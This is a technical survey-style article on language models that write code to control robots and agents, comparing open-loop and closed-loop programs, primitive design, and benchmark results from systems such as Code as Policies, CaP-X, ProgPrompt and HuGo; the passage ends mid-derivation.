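# Language-model-generated code used as robot and agent policies

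## Plans, policies and closed-loop control

A language model can control a robot by writing a program for it. When someone types "put the block in the bowl", the model writes a few lines of Python that locate objects in a camera image, do some arithmetic and send commands to the arm. This approach works wherever software can both read a situation and act on it, so models also write programs that play Minecraft or operate other software. In robotics, the approach is usually named after Code as Policies, a 2022 Google system. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of the field, dates a newer phase to 2026, when general-purpose coding agents built for repairing software began to work inside robot environments.

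A generated program of this kind usually calls primitives, ready-made functions such as "segment the cup" or "move to this pose", rather than controlling motors directly. A harness is the software around the model that supplies its context, runs its code and returns the results. An episode is one run of a task, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit.

Two generated programs can look similar but behave very differently when something goes wrong. If a block slips out of the gripper on the way to a bowl, one program sends the arm back for it, while the other moves the empty gripper to the bowl and opens it. Control engineers describe this difference in terms of feedback, which Caltech's online notes define as two or more dynamical systems connected so that each influences the other. For a robot, the two systems are the program and the world. The program's commands always influence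 the world, but the way the code is written determines whether, and how often, the world influences the program.

### One task, written four ways

An open-loop plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance that no observation made during the run can change. For the block and the bowl it might read:

```
move_to(0.42, 0.10, 0.02)      # where the block should be
close_gripper()
move_to(0.60, -0.20, 0.25)     # above the bowl
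open_gripper()
```

If the block lies three centimetres to the left of the first position, the gripper misses it and the last two lines run anyway. In *Transformational Planning of Reactive Behavior*, McDermott (1992) considered open-loop control feasible only when the controller has an excellent model of the world. In *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, Kaelbling (1987) accepted it for simple tasks in carefully engineered domains.

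A conditional plan has branches, also fixed in advance, and what the robot observes during the run selects among them:

```
move_to(LEFT_SPOT); close_gripper()
if gripper_is_empty():
    open_gripper()
    move_to(RIGHT_SPOT); close_gripper()
move_to(ABOVE_BOWL); open_gripper()
```

This version handles a block in either of two places. It fails if the block is in a third place or falls on the way to the bowl, because no branch covers either case.

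A look-then-move program senses the scene once, computes its motions and then carries them out without looking again:

```
block = locate("block")
bowl  = locate("bowl")
move_to(block); close_gripper()
move_to(above(bowl)); open_gripper()
```

Now the block can start anywhere the camera can find it, which is a large gain over both plans. The program is open-loop, although its calls to perception make it easy to mistake for a closed-loop one. It gets all its information about the scene in the first two lines, so if someone nudges the bowl after that, the block lands on the table.

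A closed-loop program observes repeatedly while acting and lets the observations change what it does next. The harness calls the function below many times a second. Each call receives the latest observation `o` and a remembered phase `h`, and returns one small command together with the phase to remember:

```
def P(o, h):
    if h == "reach":
        if o.holding:             return lift, "carry"
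        if o.gripper_shut:        return open_gripper, "reach"   # closed on air
        if at(o.hand, o.block):   return close_gripper, "reach"
        return step_towards(o.block), "reach"
    if h == "carry":
        if not o.holding:         return open_gripper, "reach"   # dropped it
        if above(o.hand, o.bowl): return open_gripper, "done"
        return step_towards(above(o.bowl)), "carry"
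    return stay_still, "done"
```

A program can be closed-loop in one part of a task and open-loop in another. Here, the hand follows the block if it moves, and the phase returns to "reach" if the block is knocked out of the gripper. But once the hand opens over the bowl, the phase becomes "done" and the program does nothing more, even if the block bounces out.

### The formula

All four versions are policies in the broad sense of the word: rules that give an action for each observation and remembered state. Kuroki, Kawaharazuka and Tang (2026), in *Learning and Transferring Closed-Loop Robot Software*, write the general form as

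$$(a_t, h_{t+1}) = P(o_t, h_t; q).$$

Here $t$ counts the steps of the episode and $q$ is the task. The observation $o_t$ is what the program may read at step $t$, such as camera images, joint positions and touch signals. It is normally much less than the full state of the world. The internal state $h_t$ is whatever the program has stored, such as the current phase of the manipulation, and it resets at the start of every episode. The program $P$ uses these to compute the command $a_t$, which goes to the robot's controller, and the new internal state $h_{t+1}$. The robot acts, the program receives a new observation $o_{t+1}$, and the computation repeats.

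A policy needs memory when the same observation can require different actions. An open hand above the bowl may be on its way to the block or may just have released it. If the inside of the bowl is hidden from the camera, only $h_t$ distinguishes the two cases.

The open-loop plan drops out as a special case. Suppose $P$ ignores $o_t$. The starting memory $h_0$ is the same in every episode, so it settles $a_0$ and $h_1$; then $h_1$ settles $a_1$ and $h_2$, and so on to the end. For a given task, $a_t$ depends on nothing but $t$. Conversely, any fixed list of actions $\alpha(0), \alpha(1), \alpha(2), \dots$ fits the formula if the memory is just a step counter:

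$$h_0 = 0, \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t + 1, \qquad a_t = \alpha(h_t).$$

In a look-then-move program, the action $a_t$ depends only on $t$ and the first observation $o_0$, which the program stores and reuses. A conditional plan with $d$ yes-or-no tests can produce at most $2^d$ different action sequences, all written in advance. In a closed-loop program, $h_t$ can retain information from every observation so far, so $a_t$ can depend on the whole history $o_0, \dots, o_t$.

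Primitives have feedback of their own. While `move_to` runs, a motor controller reads the joint angles and corrects them, however simple the program that calls it. In the robot interface from *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a single pick-and-place call covers approach, grasp, transfer, placement and retreat, and on the paper's two-armed robot, local software streams the motion at a nominal 50 updates a second. The four-line plan above is therefore closed-loop with respect to the arm's joints but open-loop with respect to the block. Calling a program closed-loop is incomplete without saying what it is closed-loop with respect to.

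### Three loops that share a name

So far the program's text has stayed the same. When a language model is available, it can change the text, which adds two loops to the one inside the program.

The loop inside the program is the one in the formula. At every step, it reads the sensors and issues a command without calling the model. Its weakness is that the rule itself may be wrong, and new observations do not correct a mistake in the code. If the test `at(o.hand, o.block)` in the example is off by two centimetres, the gripper closes on air, reopens, and closes on air in the same place again.

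Rewriting the code during an episode can help. In *VLCP*, Naouali, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model write a short Python control function for a simulated arm, and the simulator called that function at every step with new readings. Every 50 steps, the model received camera images and a summary of the scene and rewrote the function, about ten times in a 500-step episode. The median rewrite took 18.8 seconds, so the rewriting loop runs much more slowly than the control loop.

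The model can also revise the code between episodes. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), a Python controller runs a whole episode by itself, and the model then examines selected images and a log of the outcome and writes a new controller for the next attempt. Kumar keeps the model out of the episode because its outputs are slow and vary from call to call, which makes them poorly suited to motor control, and because an observation from a single moment is too noisy to diagnose a failure. A typical diagnosis is that the code negates a coordinate when it converts camera pixels into positions, an error that reacting at run time would not fix. Kuroki and colleagues also revise the program between episodes, then freeze it and run it without calling the model that wrote it.

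In some systems, the model, rather than a generated program, makes the task-level choices. In *ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026), the model issues one command that changes the world and must receive a fresh observation before it picks the next. Feedback is frequent, but it passes through the model. Kuroki and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which the model chose short action sequences and received a new observation after each. This took an average of 52.6 model calls per episode, while their frozen programs made no model calls.

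Papers use "open-loop" and "closed-loop" for all of these, often without saying which. The clearest example is *VLCP*, whose "open-loop" baseline is the same system with the model queried once per episode. The resulting function can still react to new readings at every step, so in the terms used here the baseline may well be a closed-loop program. A caption in the same paper describes each function as running "open-loop" for its 50 steps, while the main text describes it as closed-loop on observations over those same steps. The baseline succeeded on 3.5% of 57 tasks, against 35.1% when the model rewrote the code during the episode. The label could lead a reader to take 3.5% as the score of a fixed list of motions. As Li and colleagues observe, both versions had sensor feedback, so the comparison measures the value of revising the code, along with the extra model calls that revision needs.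 The baseline may also have been handicapped by the prompt, because each worked example covered a single phase of a motion and the baseline's function had to last the whole episode.

Kumar uses "closed-loop" to mean improvement from one episode to the next, and finds it missing from Code as Policies, which generates its code once. Chen and colleagues call the same family of program-writing systems "not simply open loop", since a generated program can query the world and contain reactive control. These views don't conflict, because Kumar is talking about edits to the program and Chen and colleagues about what it does while it runs. When a paper reports that closing the loop helped, the meaning of that result depends on whether the commands, the code, or only the model's weights stayed fixed in the comparison.

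### An argument from the 1980s

Researchers in classical AI debated much of this long before language models. Planning programs of the time took a starting state and a goal and produced a sequence of actions. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed specifying only the goal. The planner then cannot assume one course of events, so it must specify a reaction for every anticipated situation. The environment's behaviour during the run determines which part of the plan the robot executes.

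Ginsberg replied with a counting argument in *Universal Planning* (1989), defining a universal plan as any function from situations to primitive actions. With $n$ independent yes-or-no sensors there are $2^n$ situations, or about a billion for thirty sensors. The number of possible plans so far exceeds the number of small circuits that a typical plan needs on the order of $2^n$ logic gates to write down. Ginsberg also discussed Schoppers's example of a baby who keeps knocking over a robot's blocks. A person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and which is sensible depends on things like whose baby it is. Ginsberg concluded that an agent has "to look, to think, and only then to leap", but granted that planning ahead for reasonably likely contingencies is practical.

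Schoppers (1989) replied in the same issue of *AI Magazine* with *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, which argues that stored reactions trade memory for response time and defends using more memory, though not to the extreme. The later paper *On the Size of Reactive Plans* attributes the difficulty to requiring both speed and compactness, since complete universal plans are trivial to construct once either the limit on running time or the limit on size is removed.

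Ginsberg's count applies to arbitrary functions, and a generated program is not arbitrary. The line `step_towards(o.block)` covers every position of the block because it computes a direction instead of looking one up. It also relies on a perception primitive that reports where the block is. Ginsberg complained that Nils Nilsson had made a hard block-stacking problem easy by inventing sensors designed for it, and `locate("block")` is a similar sensor. Ginsberg's objection still applies to situations that no branch of the program anticipates. Nilsson's remedy was to make "plan" one of the stored actions, and a program that calls its language model when it runs out of branches does the same. Rewriting a program during a run also has a precedent in McDermott's 1992 planner, which kept editing a simulated robot's program while the robot was executing it and swapped in each version that it predicted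 would do better.

### What a person can approve in advance

A person who reads the open-loop plan sees every command the program will send. They can approve the commands but not the result, because the block may have moved. A conditional plan takes longer to read, but a person can still check every branch. The look-then-move program has no coordinates until `locate` returns them, though it could be paused there so that someone can check them before the arm moves. The argument that a system which only outputs plans is not an agent relies on people being able to inspect the commands before they run.

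A closed-loop program chooses its commands during the run, so no one can read the full list beforehand. A person can approve the rule, but someone then has to work out or test what it does in situations that nobody listed. A fixed program at least states its rule before the run. Li and colleagues point out that when a model picks each command as it goes, the written record contains only choices already made. If the model rewrites the program during an episode, no one may have read the code that finishes the task.

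## Choosing what the program can call

Every program in the previous section relied on ready-made functions such as `move_to` and `locate`. Someone chooses these primitives before the model writes any code, and that choice limits what the program can do. If no primitive returns a force reading, for example, no program can stop pushing when the resistance rises. The choice also determines which part of the system corrects errors quickly, because a program usually has to wait for a primitive to return before it can respond.

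### Four layers, from motors to model

In a typical arm, the lowest layer is the motor controller, which adjusts each joint towards a target angle, commonly hundreds of times a second or more. New targets may arrive less often, as on the two-armed robot mentioned earlier, which nominally receives 50 a second.

The next layer works out those targets. Inverse kinematics calculates the joint angles that put the gripper at a given position and orientation, and a motion planner also looks for a path that avoids collisions. This layer normally runs once per movement. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the code of one such layer, whose solver repeats its calculation until the joint angles settle, up to 15 times for each target.

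How quickly a generated program can react depends on the primitives it calls. The control functions in *VLCP* ran at every simulator step because each call issued one small command. In CaP-X, `move_to_joints` returns only when the movement finishes, so a program can check the scene before and after a movement but not during it.

The language model is the slowest layer. *Embodied Skill Bench* (2026) compared agents on simulated arm tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the arm directly, averaged 16.6 actions and 20.5 minutes per task, or about 74 seconds per action. A block that slips from the gripper lands in a fraction of a second, so only the lower layers can respond while it falls.

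Because the layers are separate, a program with no sensing of its own can still produce behaviour that responds to the scene:

```
vla("pick up the block")
vla("put the block in the bowl")
```

Here `vla` runs a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network trained to turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions. The two lines are an open-loop plan, but the VLA takes in new images as it moves the arm, so the hand may well follow a block that rolls away.

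The `close_gripper` function in CaP-X sends one command, advances the simulator by 30 steps and returns nothing, whether or not the fingers are holding an object. A program that depends on the grasp has to check separately whether it succeeded.

### Removing primitives one tier at a time

Fu and colleagues measured how much the choice of primitives matters. Their benchmark, CaP-Bench, uses seven of the 187 simulated tasks in CaP-X: lifting a cube, stacking cubes, wiping up a spill, fitting a nut over a peg, re-stacking cubes, lifting an object with two arms, and passing an object from one arm to the other. They tested twelve models, from a small open Qwen model to Gemini 3 Pro, with 100 trials per task in each of eight tiers.

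In the single-turn tiers, S1 to S4, the model writes one program, which runs to the end. In the multi-turn tiers, M1 to M4, it can write more programs after the first, and each starts with the scene as the previous program left it.

| Tier | Primitives | What the program or model receives |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Exact object positions from the simulator |
| S2 | High-level | Estimates from cameras and perception models |
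| S3 | Low-level, with usage examples | As S2 |
| S4 | Low-level, without examples | As S2 |
| M1 | High-level | As S2, plus printed output and error messages after each program |
| M2 | High-level | As M1, plus the current camera image |
| M3 | High-level | As M1, plus a text description of what changed |
| M4 | Low-level, with usage examples | As M3 |

With high-level primitives, a program can grasp a cube in three lines:

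```
pos, quat = sample_grasp_pose("red cube")
goto_pose(pos, quat, z_approach=0.1)
close_gripper()
```

With low-level ones, the same job looks roughly like this:

```
cam   = get_observation()["robot0_robotview"]
masks = segment_sam3_text_prompt(cam["images"]["rgb"], "red cube")
mask  = max(masks, key=lambda m: m["score"])["mask"]
grasps, scores = plan_grasp(cam["images"]["depth"], cam["intrinsics"], mask)
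grasp = cam["pose_mat"] @ grasps[scores.argmax()]        # camera frame to world frame
pos, quat = grasp[:3, 3], to_quaternion(grasp[:3, :3])   # the model must write to_quaternion
move_to_joints(solve_ik(pos + [0, 0, 0.1], quat))        # 10 cm above the grasp
move_to_joints(solve_ik(pos, quat))
close_gripper()
```

Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4. At S2 the program no longer gets exact positions, so a correct program can fail because the perception model picks out the wrong object or misjudges its position. At S3 the model has to write the geometry itself, which allows many small mistakes. For instance, the grasp planner returns poses relative to the camera, but the arm needs them relative to the world. When Fu and colleagues left out helper functions for such conversions on a real robot, the models almost always wrote their own and sometimes made mistakes. S4 also removes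 the usage examples, which had helped almost every model. Crashes explain only part of the decline, so many low-level programs must have run without errors and still failed the task.

Both versions above are look-then-move programs. Switching from one to the other tests whether a model can work out a correct pose from pixels, but it doesn't add feedback during the movement.

Seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of experience programming robots, wrote scripts with the same primitives for comparison. Their scripts averaged 88.5%, which no model matched with a single low-level program. The comparison favors the humans, who could run and debug their scripts first. The 88.5% seems to cover only six tasks. Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRUA*, list human scores for all seven, which average 82.6%. Leaving out re-stacking, where the human script succeeded 47% of the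 time, raises the average to exactly 88.5%. The models attempted re-stacking only in the multi-turn tiers, because without an image they did not write code to check how the cubes were arranged before moving them.

### Text and images between programs

Most models succeeded more often when given printed output and error messages (M1). Successful agents added print statements showing where the program had located each object, and checks such as whether one cube was now higher than another.

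Adding the raw camera image (M2) gave worse results than M1. Fu and colleagues suggest that training data rarely pairs code with images of physical tasks, so models struggle to combine them. In M3, a separate vision-language model processes the images instead. It describes the scene at the start, then reports after each program runs what has changed and whether the task is complete. M3 did better than both M1 and M2.

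The comparison does not separate the effect of text from that of images, because M3 also adds a second model and that model's judgment of whether the task is finished. The weakness may also have been specific to 2025 models. In *Embodied Skill Bench*, GPT-6 Astra received raw images from two cameras and completed 92% of tasks by direct control.

Descriptions of changes could also make up for missing primitives. Gemini 3 Pro did better with low-level primitives and repeated attempts (M4) than with high-level primitives and one attempt (S2). The model does much of the correcting in these tiers. In one cube-lifting trial, the follow-up program measured the cube's height, classified the first grasp as failed and tried again. It then printed "Retry finished." and ended without checking the second grasp, so any further correction required another call to the model.

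### CaP-Agent0

Fu and colleagues combined what had worked into CaP-Agent0, which uses low-level primitives and needs no extra training. As in M3, it receives text descriptions of changes. It also has nine helper functions that Gemini 3 Pro distilled from successful S3 programs, for tasks such as converting a rotation matrix or choosing a grasp from above. At each turn, the system generates nine candidate programs, and a model merges them into one. The merged programs tend to include fallbacks from the start, such as grasping the middle of the object if the grasp planner finds no grasp, whereas a single model often adds a fallback only after a failure.

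| Task | Human-written script | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cube lift | 93% | 97% |
| Cube stack | 73% | 98% |
| Spill wipe | 100% | 100% |
| Nut on peg | 80% | 0% |
| Cube re-stack | 47% | 89% |
| Two-arm lift | 94% | 74% |
| Two-arm handover | 91% | 20% |
| Mean | 82.6% | 68.3% |

CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human scripts on four of the seven tasks. It had two advantages over them. It could inspect the result and try again, while each script ran once, and its helper functions came from programs written for the same set of tasks. Prompting the model to distrust its own logs and demand evidence of completion did not help, and the mean fell slightly to 65.4%.

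Being able to retry also mattered on two simulated tasks with a mobile robot, each run 25 times. CaP-Agent0 picked up a radio in 56% of trials, against 36% for the human script and 24% for a single S3 program. The robot often lost sight of the radio when it came too close, and CaP-Agent0 moved the robot to get a better view. With a soda can, CaP-Agent0 and the human script both succeeded in 72% of trials, against 32% for the S3 program.

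### Whose competence a score measures

High-level primitives make robots more reliable but make benchmark scores harder to interpret. Earlier systems offered functions such as `stack_objs_in_order()`. A model that calls this function has understood the instruction, but the programmer who wrote the function had already worked out how to stack the objects.

A small model can learn to write useful robot programs when it has high-level primitives to call. Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write such programs. Before training, its stacking program moved the gripper above the green cube and opened it without first picking up the red one. Training raised its stacking success rate from 4% to 44% in simulation and from 12% to 76% on a real arm, where a human-written script reached 84%. The model learned to order the steps correctly and to calculate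 the stacking height from the cubes' sizes, while the primitives still found the cubes and chose the grasps.

High-level primitives can also rule out useful programs. On the spill task, a model with low-level primitives wrote a program that used one vision model to point to the "brown spill" and another to outline the region around that point. If that failed, the program searched for "stain" and then "brown liquid". A single `get_object_pose` call doesn't allow such a search. For these reasons, Fu and colleagues argue that benchmarks for general-purpose agents should mainly use low-level primitives.

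That makes the model's contribution easier to see but does not isolate it. The low-level set still includes a trained segmentation network and grasp planner, so an S4 score also depends on how well they work. Someone who only wants a working robot may not care how much each component contributes.

### Calling a trained policy as a function

When a VLA is used as a primitive, it turns images into motions and runs the fast feedback loop around the object. This leaves the program to choose the instruction and decide when to call the VLA, and it may also check the result. HuGo, a system for humanoid robots, has a similar structure, with generated code running above a frozen whole-body controller.

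HyMeS uses the program mainly as memory. A coding agent maintains a program that records what has happened and steers a frozen VLA through tasks where the right action depends on earlier events. Li and colleagues report that adding the program raised the VLA's success rate from 41.3% to 60.1% on twelve tasks and from 25.7% to 57.1% on a real arm. In the formula from the previous section, the program supplies the internal state $h_t$, and the VLA produces the motor-level action $a_t$ from the latest images.

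Zetta instead adds code that checks the VLA's progress and starts recovery routines. It scored 71.1%, against 32.0% for the VLA alone, on two groups of tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes the objects, positions or goals of standard tasks. In both systems, the program controls the course of the task and leaves the movement to the VLA.

SO-101 Bench gives a rough idea of how much the VLA and the generated code each contribute. In 60 matched episodes, the VLA alone succeeded in 32. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 40 when it wrote code without the VLA, and in 51 when its code called the VLA for grasps.

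A program that calls a VLA is also limited by the VLA's weaknesses. When an agent chained VLA skills into long household tasks, one picking skill worked 96.5% of the time in isolation, but the robot completed on average 19.5% of the planned steps. Li and colleagues say a major cause was that each skill had been trained from tidy starting positions, while the previous skill often left a different state. Checks between calls can help. BATON examines the wrist camera's view before each VLA call and restores the scene if an earlier step has disturbed it. On 26 long tasks it reached 63.5%, against 23.1% for Harness VLA, an earlier system that used the same VLA and coding model.

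Another limit is poorer performance on new tasks. In the results that Chu and colleagues compiled, one version of Harness VLA completed 61.0% of multi-step kitchen tasks whose templates appeared in the benchmark's training data, but only 13.8% of those with new templates. Its VLA alone completed 21.3% and 5.0%, respectively.

### What stronger models still need

Models released in the second half of 2026 need far fewer designed primitives. Chu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 only the robot's standard software interface, documentation and a few starter scripts, and it reached 99.0% on the seven CaP-Bench tasks with the simulator paused while the model was thinking. A low score can also be due more to the model than to the interface. ASPIRE, another system that writes robot programs, fitted the nut over the peg in 9% of trials with Claude Opus 4.6. Li and colleagues report that, with the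 same robot interface, this rose to 98% with Opus 5 and 100% with Opus 5.5.

*Embodied Skill Bench* tested more directly whether agents need ready-made skills, using 100 altered LIBERO-PRO tasks. Each agent either moved the gripper with basic commands or used only skills chosen from a library of 250, which included VLAs, perception tools and written guidance.

| Agent | Direct control | Skills only |
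|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11% | 63% |
| Kimi K3 | 43% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 61% |

With only skills available, four very different agents performed almost equally well, which suggests that the skills limited their performance. The skills helped the three weaker agents and held back the strongest. In direct control, the model chose each action after seeing the result of the last one, so the 92% measures how well GPT-6 Astra performs when choosing actions step by step, not how well a generated program would run on its own.

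Similar evidence comes from real robots controlled by agents that write code. In AMP1, the model controls an arm through Python and is given no grasping or placing skills. Li and colleagues report that, with Claude Opus 5.5, AMP1 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials on twelve real tasks, compared with 30 for a vision-language-action model (VLA). Only AMP1 could recover from robot errors in that comparison, but it still succeeded in 94 trials without error recovery.

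Even direct control still relies on lower layers. In *Embodied Skill Bench*, an inverse-kinematics solver rejected impossible poses, and a joint controller carried out the valid ones. For the strongest models, ready-made skills now mainly save time. GPT-6 Astra took 20.5 minutes per task under direct control and 3.4 minutes with skills only. In a compromise between the two, GPT-6 Astra handled planning and recovery, while Jev, a model that picks from a list of options, chose each small movement. This setup took 8.7 minutes per task and succeeded in 81% of tasks.

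## Writing feedback into the program

Once someone has chosen the primitives, a program's ability to correct itself depends on where it calls them, such as whether `locate` runs once or inside a loop. In ordinary Python, a `while` loop can repeat an observation, an `if` statement can select a response, and a variable can keep information for later. Roboticists had long written such programs by hand when language models began to write them from a sentence of English in 2022.

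### From comments to code

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, used Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, without any robot training. Their prompts included import lines naming the robot functions it could call, such as `get_pos`, which returns an object's position, and `put_first_on_second`, which picks up one object and places it on another or at a given point. The prompts also included example commands, written as Python comments, each followed by code that carries it out. A new command went at the end as another comment, and Codex wrote the code that followed.

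Codex received only text. On the real robots, the perception functions ran detectors that search an image for whatever a phrase describes, and a depth camera was used to turn each detection into a position. The generated code could then do exact arithmetic on these positions, which mattered because the model was poor at geometry in prose. On 51 questions about lists of object positions, it got 35% right when it answered directly, 58% when it reasoned step by step in words and 98% when it wrote code.

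The model could also call functions that did not exist yet. The harness parsed the generated code for calls to undefined functions and prompted the model to write each one. For a command about blocks above a certain size, the model called `get_objs_bigger_than_area_th`. The body it wrote called another undefined function, `get_obj_bbox_area`, which multiplied the sides of a bounding box. The harness repeated the search on each new function until every function was defined. With the largest Codex model, this raised the pass rate on 37 robot-themed programming problems from 81% to 95%.

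### One loop, line by line

One command told the robot to keep moving the red block to the right, 5 cm at a time, as long as it was left of the blue bowl. The prompt held only two examples, neither with a loop. Apart from the line numbers and a shortened variable name, the model wrote:

```
while get_pos("red block")[0] < get_pos("blue bowl")[0]:   # 1
    target = get_pos("red block") + [0.05, 0]              # 2
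    put_first_on_second("red block", target)               # 3
```

Line 1 measures the positions of the block and the bowl and compares their first coordinates, which increase from left to right. If the block is level with the bowl or past it, the program ends. Otherwise, line 2 measures the block's position again and adds 5 cm to its first coordinate to get the target. Line 3 picks the block up and puts it down at the target. After line 3 returns, line 1 runs again with new measurements.

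If someone moves the bowl 20 cm further away, the robot makes about four more moves. If the block slips out of the gripper halfway, the next pass starts from wherever the block landed. The program can't react sooner because the pick-and-place call has to finish first. The loop also has no limit, so if the gripper can't lift the block, the measured position never changes and the robot keeps trying.

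Other loops in the paper react faster. To move right until an apple appears, the program keeps setting a sideways velocity while `detect_object("apple")` returns false, so the camera check can run as the robot moves. The program doesn't reset the velocity to zero after the loop, so whether the robot stops depends on how the velocity primitive was implemented.

The position of a check affects which failures it can catch. Another program moves the gripper towards a Coke can until `obj_in_gripper` returns true, then closes the fingers, shifts the can 10 cm and opens them. Because the test runs before the fingers close, it can only show that the can is between them. The program doesn't test again, so if the can slips out during the move, the program finishes as if it had delivered the can.

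Codex also wrote a controller for balancing a pole on a cart, a standard toy problem. It computes

$$u = k_p\,\theta + k_d\,\dot\theta, \qquad k_p = k_d = 1,$$

where $\theta$ is the pole's angle from upright and $\dot\theta$ is how fast that angle is changing. The cart goes left if $u$ is negative and right otherwise. This is closed-loop control in the strict sense, with a new command for every reading, but it works only if the pole starts near upright. Setting both gains to 1 happened to be good enough. For harder problems someone might have to tune them from the results of a run, which the system could not do.

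The programs used variables as memory. A mobile robot in an office kitchen stored its earlier positions and referred back to them in later commands. To handle "Undo that", the model used its earlier programs, which the harness had added to the prompt along with the command for each.

### What the 2022 experiments scored

Liang and colleagues tested 14 kinds of task in simulation that involved rearranging coloured blocks and bowls, with 50 trials per task. They compared the generated programs with CLIPort, a neural policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations, and with a language model that planned in words. The planner could not attempt the spatial tasks, which need numerical positions.

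| Tasks | CLIPort | Plan in words | Generated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step, familiar | 78.8% | 86.4% | 97.2% |
| Multi-step, new instructions and objects | 0% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Spatial, familiar | 97.3% | – | 89.3% |
| Spatial, new instructions and objects | 1.3% | – | 62.0% |

CLIPort reacts to each new image but, unlike a generated program, has no rule for when to stop. The simulator therefore ended its run as soon as it succeeded. Without that help, its success rate fell from 78.8% to 18.4%.

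None of the 14 tasks requires the robot to watch for a change. The scores therefore show how well the model turned commands into correct placements, but provide little evidence of how well it used feedback. The feedback loops on real robots appear only as demonstrations, without success rates.

The paper describes other limits. A program can react only to what the perception functions can describe and act only through the primitives it has. At the time, no vision-language model could determine whether a trajectory was "bumpy". The system could not handle commands much more complex than the examples, such as building a house from the blocks. It also treated every command as feasible and could not check in advance whether a program was correct. Liang and Zeng (2022) added in a blog post about the work, *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, that unchecked programs might make hardware behave in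 unintended ways.

### Checks with fallback actions

Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022), in *ProgPrompt*, built feedback around preconditions. Their prompt listed the available actions, the objects in the scene and a few example programs. In these, an assertion states what must be true before the next action, and an `else` line gives a fallback if it is false. For putting salmon in a microwave, the generated program amounts to this in ordinary Python:

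```
if not close_to("salmon"):     find("salmon")
grab("salmon")
if not in_hands("salmon"):     find("salmon"); grab("salmon")
if not close_to("microwave"):  find("microwave")
if not is_open("microwave"):   open("microwave")
put_in("salmon", "microwave")
```

This is a conditional plan with four tests, so it allows at most 16 action sequences. Each test runs once, so if the second `grab` also fails, the robot goes to the microwave empty-handed.

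The main test ran ten tasks five times each in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities. GPT-3 succeeded in 34% of runs with the checks and 28% without them, a difference of three runs out of 50. When the example programs had no explanatory comments, the checks made a larger difference, raising success from 18% to 30%. Codex reached 40% with both checks and comments, and an earlier method that planned in free text never completed a task.

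VirtualHome is deterministic, so the checks in it guarded against wrong assumptions, such as that the microwave is already open, rather than chance failures like a slipped grasp. The checks also relied on privileged state, because the harness looked up the relevant objects in the simulator's records and prompted the language model to judge whether the assertion held. On a real arm, where grasps do slip, Singh and colleagues left the checks out because they could not track the state reliably.

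They also found that the fallbacks did not cover every case. For example, a robot might locate an object inside a cabinet but have no step for opening the door.

### A program evaluated at every time step

*HuGo* (Choi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.4 to write policies for a humanoid robot that walks up to objects and handles them. The generated code has the same form as the general policy in the first section.

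The observation at each step is a list of numbers giving the robot's position, heading and velocity, its hand positions and body height, the positions of the relevant objects, and the previous command. It contains no images. The program returns ten numbers: three for walking and turning, three for the position of each hand, and one for body height. A whole-body controller, a neural network that stays fixed throughout, converts these into joint targets. The program runs 50 or 10 times a second, depending on which of two such controllers is used.

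The prompt described the task, the robot, the observations and the commands, but gave no example policies and no skills to call, so the model had to determine where the robot should stand and when it should reach. In the button task, the button's position, height and direction change every episode. The memory might store the current phase, which progresses from approaching to aligning to pressing, while the current readings determine the commands within each phase.

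First drafts were often wrong, so the model revised them. Choi and colleagues ran each program from 100 starting states, and the model wrote a function to analyze the first failed run. The function returned a short numerical summary and picked out important moments. Using the summary and ten video frames, the model diagnosed the failure and proposed a small edit. The system kept the edit only if the success rate rose, and stopped after three rejected edits in a row. Although the finished program uses only numbers, revised programs averaged 53% with the video and 30% without it in a comparison on four tasks.

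Programs for the same task varied widely, so the main results use the best of ten. Generating and revising ten programs cost about $11 in model calls. The scores below come from tests on 100 new starting states with the more accurate of the two whole-body controllers.

| Task | Reinforcement learning | Generated code before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck under low gates | 11% | 100% | 100% |
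| Turn sideways through narrow gates | 0% | 67% | 96% |
| Push a button | 7% | 74% | 80% |
| Push a box to a target | 2% | 49% | 89% |
| Lift a box | 0% | 45% | 76% |

The reinforcement-learning policies had the same observations and commands as the generated code. On the box-pushing task, they often pushed the box onto the target and then straight off again, although it had to stay there for a second. The generated code writes out the stages of the task. HDMI, which learns each task from a human demonstration, is a stronger comparison. Both HDMI and the generated code opened a door in essentially every trial, but HDMI carried and placed a box in 98% of trials, compared with 81% for the generated code.

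On a real robot, with a motion-capture system supplying the positions, the success rate of one button-pressing program fell from 90% in simulation to 20%, because the hand stopped a few centimetres short. As the model revised the code using real runs, success rose to 50%, 60% and then 90%, with ten trials at each stage. The edits moved the press target further in by a fixed margin and held the press for longer. The program received the hand's measured position at every step but did not use it to correct the shortfall, which it could probably have done by moving the target until the hand arrived.

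*RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark for robot agents, now offers step-by-step control of this kind as an optional tool. The agent submits a program, which runs until it reaches a step limit, a stop condition or an error. The benefit of writing programs seems to depend on what the programs contain. In *RUIBench* (2026), programs raised Claude Code's success rate by 11.0 percentage points, and just over half of its programs observed the world after acting. OpenAI's current coding agent, also called Codex, gained only 2.7 points, and its typical program was a single line.

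### What another try is worth

Suppose a robot must grasp three objects and each grasp works with probability 0.7. Without any checking, it gets all three with probability $0.7^3 \approx 0.34$. Now let the program check each grasp and make up to three tries per object. Assume that the tries are independent and that the check never rejects a good grasp. If a try works with probability $p$ and the check detects a miss with probability $d$, the program reaches the second try with probability $(1-p)d$ and the third with probability $((1-p)d)^2$. The chance of getting one object is then

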